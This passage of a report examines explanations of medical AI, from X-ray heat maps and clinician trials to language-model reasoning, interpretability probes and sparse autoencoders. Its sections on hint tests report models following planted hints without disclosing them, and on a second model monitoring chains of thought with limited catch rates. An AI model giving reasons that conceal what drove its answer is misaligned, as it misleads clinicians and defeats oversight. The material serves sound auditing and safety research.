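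An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no sign of the problem, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. The maps did differ, but an auditor with a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and the difference wouldn't identify the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. In an audit, a person would also have to recognise what the explanation had detected.

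Adebayo and colleagues studied how people interpret explanations by asking 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, after a warning |
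|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made participants a little more cautious about the defective model, but not enough to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning about possible shortcuts and the concept test rejected it. A concept test measures whether a chosen property, such as stripes, raises the model's score. Someone has to think of the property first and define it with example images.

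### Whether clinicians catch more errors

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They did the first two cases without AI. In the next six they saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, and about half of the participants also saw heat maps.

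One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had intended the explanations to be obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model.

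| | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | 63.9% |

Heat maps improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the bias, or none of it. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI. This is a problem for any rule that relies on clinicians to review the basis of a model's output, because these clinicians were shown that basis unusually clearly and still followed the model.

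The trial was a web survey, so participants may have taken less care than they would with their own patients. Radiologists might also have understood the heat maps better.

An explanation has less to add when the model is already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In another study, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM as highly understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings measure plausibility, and clinicians could rate an unfaithful map just as highly. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

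Some encouraging results come from tests that couldn't have detected automation bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. Suppose an explanation raises the share of clinicians who follow the advice from 70% to 90%, whether or not the advice is right. In a study with only correct advice, the explanation would seem to help, but when the advice is wrong, it would cause another 20 in every 100 clinicians to follow it.

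Researchers can also make the explanation wrong while keeping the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for ten cases, shuffling the reasons shown with recommended insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If shuffled reasons improve clinicians' accuracy and confidence as much as the real ones do, the benefit doesn't come from the content of the explanations. Ten cases are too few to measure this precisely, but the method would work in a larger trial.

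Trials of treatment advice need a similar control. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and used an AI decision support system. A physician who changes a plan after advice may be correcting a mistake or showing automation bias, so researchers have to judge whether the new plan is better. With a language model, the advice and a fluent justification usually appear in the same text, so a trial needs to randomise physicians to right or wrong advice, with or without the justification, to separate their effects.

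### Explanations for developers and auditors

Defenders of post hoc explanations can reply that developers and auditors may benefit from them even if clinicians at the bedside don't. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends that radiologists and developers review explanations together to find shortcuts and other failures. They can look at hundreds of cases and follow up anything odd. DeGrave and colleagues worked this way when heat maps led them to test the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

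The planted-shortcut results only partly support this reply. Heat maps did reveal a visible tag to someone who knew to look at images containing it, but they also highlighted tags that the network ignored, and they were unreliable for the blur. Once an auditor suspects a tag, adding it to other images, as Adebayo and colleagues did, is a better test and needs no heat map.

Auditors can still use heat maps to form suspicions and then test them. The maps don't have to be very reliable for this, because a false lead only leads to one more experiment. But a set of maps that shows nothing suspicious is no evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, and an audit report shouldn't present it as such.

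Auditors could also monitor a model by tracking its heat maps across many patients. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet-121 from NIH to Stanford data, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. The transformer's maps became more concentrated there overall. As with other kinds of monitoring, staff would still have to check whether the model had become less accurate.

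## The reasons a language model gives

A language model can give reasons for its answer in words. Unlike a heat map, which a separate method computes, these reasons are output from the same model that gave the answer. Many models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a model generates each word from all the text so far, the chain of thought can affect the answer, but reasons the model writes afterward can't.

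Developers of the leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought. A doctor usually sees only the final response, which may give different reasons from the chain of thought, so an audit report should state which text the auditors examined.

### Correctness, dependence and disclosure

An auditor can test three properties of the reasons a model gives for an answer. The reasons are medically correct if every statement in them about the patient and about medicine is true. The answer depends on the reasons if changing them would change the answer. The reasons are complete if they include everything that influenced the answer. The term "faithfulness" covers the last two properties.

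By reading a model's reasoning, a doctor can check only its correctness, because reasoning can be correct and thorough without having caused the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. To test the other two properties, an auditor has to change something and run the case again.

### One patient, three tests

Suppose a 28-year-old woman has a sore throat and fever. A swab confirms a streptococcal infection, and her record lists no drug allergies. The model must choose between penicillin, azithromycin and ciprofloxacin. It writes that the swab shows streptococcus, that she has no allergies and that penicillin is the usual first choice, and it chooses penicillin. The reasons and the choice are medically correct.

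In a hint test, the auditor adds a sentence that favours a wrong answer, such as "A colleague recommends ciprofloxacin" (a drug that works poorly against streptococcus), and runs the case many times with and without it. Suppose the model chooses ciprofloxacin in 1 of 50 runs without the hint and in 31 of 50 with it. The hint clearly affected the answer. If only 6 of those 31 responses mention the colleague, the other 25 omit what was probably the main influence. A model can also mention a hint without relying on it. The scoring rules in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguish models that use a hint from those that note it only after reaching an answer on clinical grounds.

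In a truncation test, the auditor cuts the reasoning off after the swab result and makes the model answer immediately. If the model still chooses penicillin, it didn't need the remaining steps. *MamaReason* (2026) distinguishes this test from checking which diagnosis the unfinished text already states, since a model may be able to give an answer it hasn't yet written down.

The auditor can also corrupt the reasoning, for example by changing the second step to "she had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin", and let the model continue. A switch to azithromycin suggests that the answer depends on the written text. If the model stays with penicillin, it may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have rechecked the record and found no allergy, as a careful doctor would. A switch can also mislead, because the model may defer to whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) identifies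 this problem in tests of medical models that read images.

In an altered-fact test, the auditor leaves the model's reasoning unchanged and adds a severe penicillin allergy to the patient's record, which makes azithromycin the correct answer.

| | Model switches to azithromycin | Model stays with penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the allergy | Reasoning and answer change together | The answer contradicts the reasoning |
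| Reasoning doesn't mention the allergy | The allergy moved the answer without disclosure | The model overlooked the allergy |

The auditor should also change a fact that doesn't matter, such as the patient's age from 28 to 31, to see how often the answer changes. Asking the model which fact would change its answer is no substitute for testing the changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats the ability to answer that question as a separate one, which a model may have even if its explanations are unfaithful.

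### Hints in medical questions

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could favour an answer because of its position in the list of options, without mentioning this in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The rate at which these models disclosed the hints that influenced them was often below 20%, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026).

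*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a hint test of three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The hint stated that a particular option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option named in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
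| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Claude disclosed the hint far more often than the other models but followed it about as often. The position of the options barely affected the same models' answers, so Turpin's result may not hold for newer models. The hint test was also crude, because developers train these models to follow users' instructions, and a flat statement that option B is correct resembles an instruction more than anything in a patient's record.

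Linzmayer and Elhadad used more realistic hints on 8,627 medical questions. They added a sentence that either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that the option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they checked whether the response mentioned the added sentence.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
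| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response didn't mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response didn't mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more and appeared in fewer responses. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when attributed to the patient.

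When a response doesn't mention the hint, the model may or may not have been misled. The model chose the wrong option in only 2% to 15% of responses that didn't mention false evidence, compared with 61% to 88% of those that didn't mention an assertion. A doctor who doesn't know which kind of misleading text is in the record can't tell which of these error rates applies.

The chain of thought was much more informative than the final response. The two models that reveal it, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of their chains. Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore tested whether a second, weaker model could spot misled answers by reading either text. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of normal answers, it caught 46% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from the chain of thought, and 78% when given a description of what to look for. The best result from any final response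 was 32%. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote that description after studying the same data.

Even that rate would produce many false alarms in a hospital. If 10 of 1,000 answers were misled, the monitor would catch about eight of them but flag about 50 sound answers, so only one alarm in seven would be correct. Hospitals that use the leading commercial models can't set up this kind of monitor unless the developer shares the chain of thought.

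### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, most of them small, by editing both questions and reasoning. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, changes to age, sex, severity or the presence of a symptom affected neither the reasoning text nor the answer in 72.9% of cases. The reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5%. But two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and leaving out a detail that has no bearing on the answer isn't clearly a flaw in the reasoning.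 So the 72.9% figure doesn't measure how often the models missed something important.

Xu and colleagues also deleted, cut short or altered steps in the reasoning. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't improve accuracy in the nine ordinary open models either. These results are good evidence that small models don't need the reasoning to answer multiple-choice exam questions, but weaker evidence about larger models or harder cases. The models could still read the original question, so they may have corrected the damaged steps.

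Linzmayer and Elhadad ruled out that possibility for one model. They took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied increasingly long opening portions of each chain into a version of the question without the hint, and had the model answer 30 times for each portion. Any shift towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the copied text. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half after 35% of the chain with false evidence, and after 72% with a bare assertion.

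So a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions it. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues. A model may not need its reasoning to answer an easy question, but its reasoning can still push it towards a wrong answer on another question. The later rise after an assertion is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't compare it with normal reasoning, in which a model may also settle on its answer late.

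### Whether the answer depends on the facts cited

Other researchers take the facts a model cites out of the question and check whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked their three models to quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step, then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed for about 10% of steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed cited clinical concepts from 150 MedQA questions and found that six models' answers changed for 23.3% of the questions.

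Neither figure measures the share of reasons that are true causes. If fever, a swollen joint and a blood test all point to the same infection, removing any one of them may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. An auditor can detect smaller effects by checking the model's scores for each diagnosis. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, sharply lowered that diagnosis's lead in two models. Only one of them changed its answer, so a test of answers alone would have missed the effect in the other.

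Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when Afolabi and colleagues removed steps. They also report that removal helped more often than it harmed, but this is misleading because they compared the share of wrong answers that removal corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers depended less on the cited concepts than wrong answers did (21.2% against 39.8%), and suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so any change to the question is more likely to alter them. The study's score doesn't subtract changes in the answer that occur when a model is asked the same question twice. Some of the paper's figures also differ between tables, so the 23.3% is best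 treated as a rough estimate.

### Citations

A citation raises three questions of its own. Does the source exist, does it support the claim, and did the answer depend on it?

Software can answer the first question quickly. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers looked up 1,147 article numbers in PubMed, the main index of medical research. A language model then compared 200 claims from their own system with the abstracts cited for them, and classified 1.0% of the abstracts as contradicting the claim. Some of the other 99% may have been irrelevant to the claim rather than supporting it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends also checking whether a supporting source is adequate for the decision at hand.

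Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured support more strictly. They built a research system that retrieves sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave 14 models the same sections and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages of all the claims each model made in answering 222 questions.

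| | Has an accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the stronger models' failures, the quotation left out part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation supported taking aspirin but didn't mention the 12 weeks. Of its 645 claims with an accurate quotation, only two had no support in the quotation and none contradicted it. Claude's longer sentences explain part of its low score. Most models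 improved when the researchers asked for quotations that covered every point.

These rates come from favourable conditions. Another model wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the evidence. A product that searches the whole medical literature could do worse. Zhang and colleagues report that SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of the web sources that models cite, found that at least half of the responses were not fully supported. That audit counted whole responses, which is a harder standard than counting individual claims. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if its errors were independent, only about half of its answers would be fully supported (0.756^2.4 ≈ 0.51).

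None of these checks shows that the model used the source, because the retrieved guideline may match what the model had already learned in training. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) uses a design that can test this by having a model answer the same question with and without article summaries. An auditor could also change the retrieved text. If the altered guideline recommended ciprofloxacin for the woman with the sore throat, a model that relied on it would switch from penicillin. If the model kept penicillin, its advice would be safer, but its answer would not depend on the guideline it cites.

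*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) identifies the features that made a passage rank first in a search. But a model can ignore that passage, so explaining the search also doesn't show whether the model used it.

### Are unfaithful reasons still useful?

Some researchers think a model's stated reasons can help a clinician even if they had no effect on the answer. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" but accept that it may help a reader check the answer. The doctor can verify the medical content against the chart or a quoted guideline, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

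The opposing view is that fluent reasons make a bad answer more convincing. Checking each statement exposes false ones but not omissions. A model that follows the colleague's hint might write that ciprofloxacin is an antibiotic, that it treats many bacterial infections and that the patient isn't allergic to it. A doctor could confirm all three statements and still prescribe the wrong drug. Doctors who know the usual treatment would notice the mistake, but they need the explanation least.

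The reader's knowledge therefore matters a great deal. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 real patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally. The groups were small and answered different questions, but the result offers little evidence that patients can use a model's reasons to detect poor advice. In the pneumonia trial by Jabbour and colleagues, even clinicians followed a biased model when shown explanations of its errors, although these were heat maps rather than written reasons.

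The first view is right about the statements a clinician checks. It doesn't justify trusting the unchecked ones, or expecting the model to reason the same way about the next patient. A hospital can reduce the danger from omissions by showing doctors the notes and documents the model received, along with its reasons. A doctor could then see the colleague's recommendation, or an old diagnostic error that staff had copied from note to note, even if the model didn't mention it.

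## What can be read from a model's internal computation

An auditor with white-box access to a model can inspect its parameters and internal activity as well as its outputs, to look for influences on those outputs that the model's written explanations omit. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, has 34 layers and represents each word or part of a word as 2,560 numbers at each layer. A single number seldom corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise, because networks represent more properties than there are numbers in each list. They store each property as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. Researchers try to interpret these lists with probes, sparse autoencoders, interventions and attribution graphs.

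### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some piece of information is present in a model's internal activity. To find out whether a model registers that a case is an emergency, an auditor runs cases with known answers through it, records the numbers x₁, x₂, … at one layer, and finds the weights that best separate emergencies from the rest:

probe score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The auditor then tests the probe on new cases. If it does well, the information is present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe can't support a stronger claim than this, so it can't show that the model uses the information. A pneumonia model, for example, may encode race without using it.

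The auditor needs to test the probe on new cases, because a probe with 2,560 weights can fit almost any labels for 60 cases perfectly, even random ones. The auditor should also try a classifier that uses only the words of the case. If "crushing chest pain" is enough to identify most emergencies, a successful probe doesn't show that the model has computed anything beyond the wording of the case.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (first circulated as *Internal representation, not clinical knowledge*), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used probes to study why language models give different triage advice when they must choose a letter from A to D than when they answer in their own words. They gave 60 cases to three models and tested whether a probe could identify the emergencies from a model's activity, both as it read the case and just before it wrote a letter.

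| | Probe's AUROC while reading | Probe's AUROC before the letter | Model's correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 | 75.0% |

The probes did equally well in both answer formats while the models processed the case. The design almost guarantees this result, because the case comes before the instructions and later text can't affect how these models process earlier text. The drop in probe performance just before the answer letter is more informative, and the researchers conclude that the format matters most when the model selects its answer.

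Qwen3-8B chose the right letter in 75% of cases, even though the probe did no better than chance on the internal state from which the model answered. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that information is absent. The information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, or the model may retrieve it from the case text in a later layer. The measurement could also have lost it, because the researchers ran their probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder that missed about a third of Qwen's activity.

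For Gemma 3 4B, a test that did not examine its internals explained more than the probes did. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which option, the model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it achieved when answering in its own words. Most of its problem lay in how the original answer key assigned letters to options.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild x from z:

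z = max(0, E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Each entry of z is the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of D is the pattern that this feature adds to the model's activity. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

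Suppose a chest X-ray model has only two internal numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three patterns: (1, 0) for an enlarged heart, (0, 1) for fluid in the lungs, and (0.6, 0.8) for both together. An image produces the activity (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this activity as 3 × "enlarged heart" plus 4 × "fluid", with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × "both", with a penalty of 5λ. The two reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.

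The features come without names. To name one, researchers collect the images or texts that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They then check whether the name predicts which other cases activate the feature. If it does, they can claim that the name fits, but not yet that the model uses the feature.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, did this for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They expanded its 512 internal numbers into 8,192 features, of which about 16 were active for a typical image. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, wrote names for the features, then used the names to pick out the images that activated each feature from a balanced set, where guessing is right half the time. It was right at least 70% of the time for 21 distinct names, compared with two for MedCLIP's raw numbers. The best name,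 which described severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, reached 82%.

With thousands of features, some names will score well by luck. If MedGemma judged 20 images per feature, guessing would score 70% or higher on about 6% of the features. Renzulli and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the names among the features, which lowered the scores. They did not have a clinician check the names.

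Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, studied a medical image model, BiomedParse, and a general one, DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. In identifying anatomy, ten features recovered 87.8% of the AUROC obtained from BiomedParse's full activity, and 82.4% for DINOv3. The images show normal anatomy, so the study provides little evidence about features for disease.

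Measurements taken over time are harder to interpret, because a clinical pattern such as shock involves several variables over several hours. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built an autoencoder whose features each cover a few variables and up to four time periods. They applied it to five models that predict death, readmission or a long stay from the first two days of intensive care, using 28,626 stays from one database and 46,140 from another. To test the explanations, they replaced the measurements each method ranked most important and scored how much the prediction changed. Their method scored highest on four of the five models, with 0.086 on one of them against 0.063 for the next-best method. On the fifth, it scored 0.016, while the best method scored 0.071.

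Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of the features' names, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The features are coherent partly because training rewards those that stay within one organ system. Removing the time periods and the grouping by organ system cut the share of features that fitted a single system from 91.9% to 36.9%, but hardly changed the effect on predictions. So the method makes features more readable without making them much more faithful. In a separate comparison, a language model wrote explanations based on the features, and both the model and the clinicians preferred these to explanations based on single measurements. That advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the features' names.

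### Interventions on internal features

To find out whether a feature affects the output, an auditor changes it and lets the rest of the model run. Removing a feature means subtracting its pattern d, multiplied by its strength z:

new activity = x − z × d

An auditor can also add the pattern (called steering) or copy the feature's strength from another case. If either change alters the output more than a random pattern of the same size does, the feature affects the output in the cases tested.

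*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used interventions to study why medical models that read images change their answers when a question is reworded. For example, a model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the questions mean the same thing. The benchmark pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rewordings, and models changed their answers 3% to 37% of the time. A low rate isn't necessarily good. MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often than MedGemma-4B, but 85.0% of its answers also stayed the same when the image was blank, compared with 66.4% for the smaller model.

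The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine 158 answers from MedGemma-4B that changed with the wording of the question. Feature 3818 repeatedly differed between the two wordings. It was strongly active for formal questions, which made the model more inclined to say no, and nearly inactive for casual ones. Subtracting the change in this feature undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average, but reversed only 23 of the 158 answers (15%).

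The two figures are compatible. Suppose a positive score means yes, and rewording a question moves the score from +1 to −2. Recovering 45% of that shift brings the score back to −0.65, which still means no. The feature is therefore a partial cause, and four others the researchers tested also had an effect.

Setting the feature to zero for every question cut the share of questions with contradictory answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Setting random features to zero had no effect. But rewriting every question in one standard form, which requires no access to the model's internals, cut the share to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

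The paper also gives a rate of 6.7% for this model on X-rays from the same hospital, probably because that figure counts rewordings instead of questions. With 2.7 rewordings per question, a 6.7% rate per rewording would affect about 17% of questions if the changes were independent.

### Disease groups in language models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that correspond to broad groups of disease. They ran up to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries through each of 11 open models and used billing codes to sort the notes into 17 groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The best single feature for a group separated its notes from the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. In the Qwen models, only two or three of the ten best features for a group responded to a bare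 diagnosis, so most were not simply detecting disease names. Fewer than one in ten responded to notes from a neighbouring group.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers asked them to choose the group for each note and added that group's pattern to their activity. The table shows how this changed the probability of the correct answer for six of the models.

| | Before | Change, in percentage points | Change beyond that from random patterns |
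|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because random patterns sometimes lower the probability. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use these patterns. The evidence is good for the Qwen models but weak for several of the Gemma models, where the effect is tiny or no larger than that of random patterns.

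The task has two weaknesses. The notes included the section that states the diagnosis, so the models didn't have to make one. The list of options printed in the paper pairs 11 of the 17 group names with the wrong codes. For example, it gives circulatory diseases the codes 460–519, which belong to respiratory diseases. If the models saw this list, the correct answer was ambiguous for many notes.

The study gives a clear example of information that is present but has little effect. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the disease group was about equally readable at most depths, but steering moved the probability of the correct answer by 0.283 at one depth and by only 0.022 at others. An auditor who finds a feature with a probe and intervenes at only one layer could easily conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

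When three of the models wrote their own diagnoses, steering towards the right group added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. The researchers also tested whether clinicians prefer answers for which the relevant pattern was more active. Overall, the pattern predicted the preferred answer 56% of the time, which could be chance. In the quarter of answer pairs where its activity differed most, it did so 76% of the time. Only two people rated the answers, a surgeon in training and a medical student.

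Interventions can also fail. Fraile Navarro and colleagues altered the features most closely associated with the multiple-choice format in Gemma 3 4B, and at most two of 60 answers changed. They cite another triage study in which four kinds of intervention failed to correct a model's errors reliably, although its internal activity distinguished the urgent cases well. Such a failure is weak evidence that the model does not use a feature, because the model may be able to reach the same answer in other ways.

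### The attribution graph of a diagnosis

An attribution graph traces how a model's features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with an approximation made of features and run the prompt through it. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then drop the weakest links and group similar features. The graph also has nodes for activity the features failed to capture. Because the graph describes an approximation, researchers test it by intervening on the original model. If the predicted changes follow, they can claim that a feature lies on the path from this prompt to this answer.

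In March 2025, Anthropic published the method together with a second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Willison, 2025). The researchers gave the model a case that Khosravi recounts for radiologists in *Beyond Explainability*. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which symptom the doctor should ask about if limited to one more. The model suggested visual disturbances, and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine.

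Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, which the prompt never mentioned. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) asks whether the model had recognised this condition or had linked the symptoms to the question in a more superficial way. In the graph, the words of the case activate features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, liver conditions and the location of the pain. These activate a feature for pre-eclampsia and competing features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The pre-eclampsia feature then activates features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine.

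The researchers tested this by suppressing the pre-eclampsia feature. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia became less active, and the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. If the model had linked the symptoms directly to visual disturbances, suppressing the diagnosis should have made little difference. The new question is stronger evidence than just any change in output, because random damage would seldom produce a sensible question about the next most likely disease.

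Khosravi calls this causal understanding rather than correlation, which is fair for this prompt. But the model may not use the same steps for another pregnant patient, or for a case presented as disorganised notes. An auditor would have to repeat the intervention on many cases to make a general claim.

### Features that merge, split or change

A sparse autoencoder is designed to activate few features at a time, which can mislead an auditor. In the two-number example, the "both" feature activated in place of the "enlarged heart" feature, even though the patient had an enlarged heart. Researchers call this absorption. A search for images that activate "enlarged heart" would miss this patient. Autoencoders can also split one concept among several features. Of the 21 names that Renzulli and colleagues list, three describe an enlarged heart with fluid in the lungs, and none describes an enlarged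 heart alone.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues reduce the problem by studying broad disease groups and combining many features for each. That works for their purpose, but an audit often concerns something as narrow as one drug allergy. Wesp and colleagues use nested autoencoders, in which a small set of features must rebuild the model's activity by itself before larger sets add detail. This should make it harder for narrow features to absorb broad ones. The method did produce features ranging from common to rare, but the study didn't measure absorption directly.

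Autoencoders retrained on the same data can also learn different features, though the newer clinical results are fairly reassuring. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a fresh autoencoder on a medical model and compared its patterns for the 17 disease groups with those from an existing one. The average similarity was 0.835, where 1 means identical. When Yeo and colleagues repeated their whole procedure, the similarity was 0.724. Individual features may vary more than these broad patterns, so a finding that depends on one numbered feature needs to be repeated with another autoencoder.

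### Untrained networks and unexplained activity

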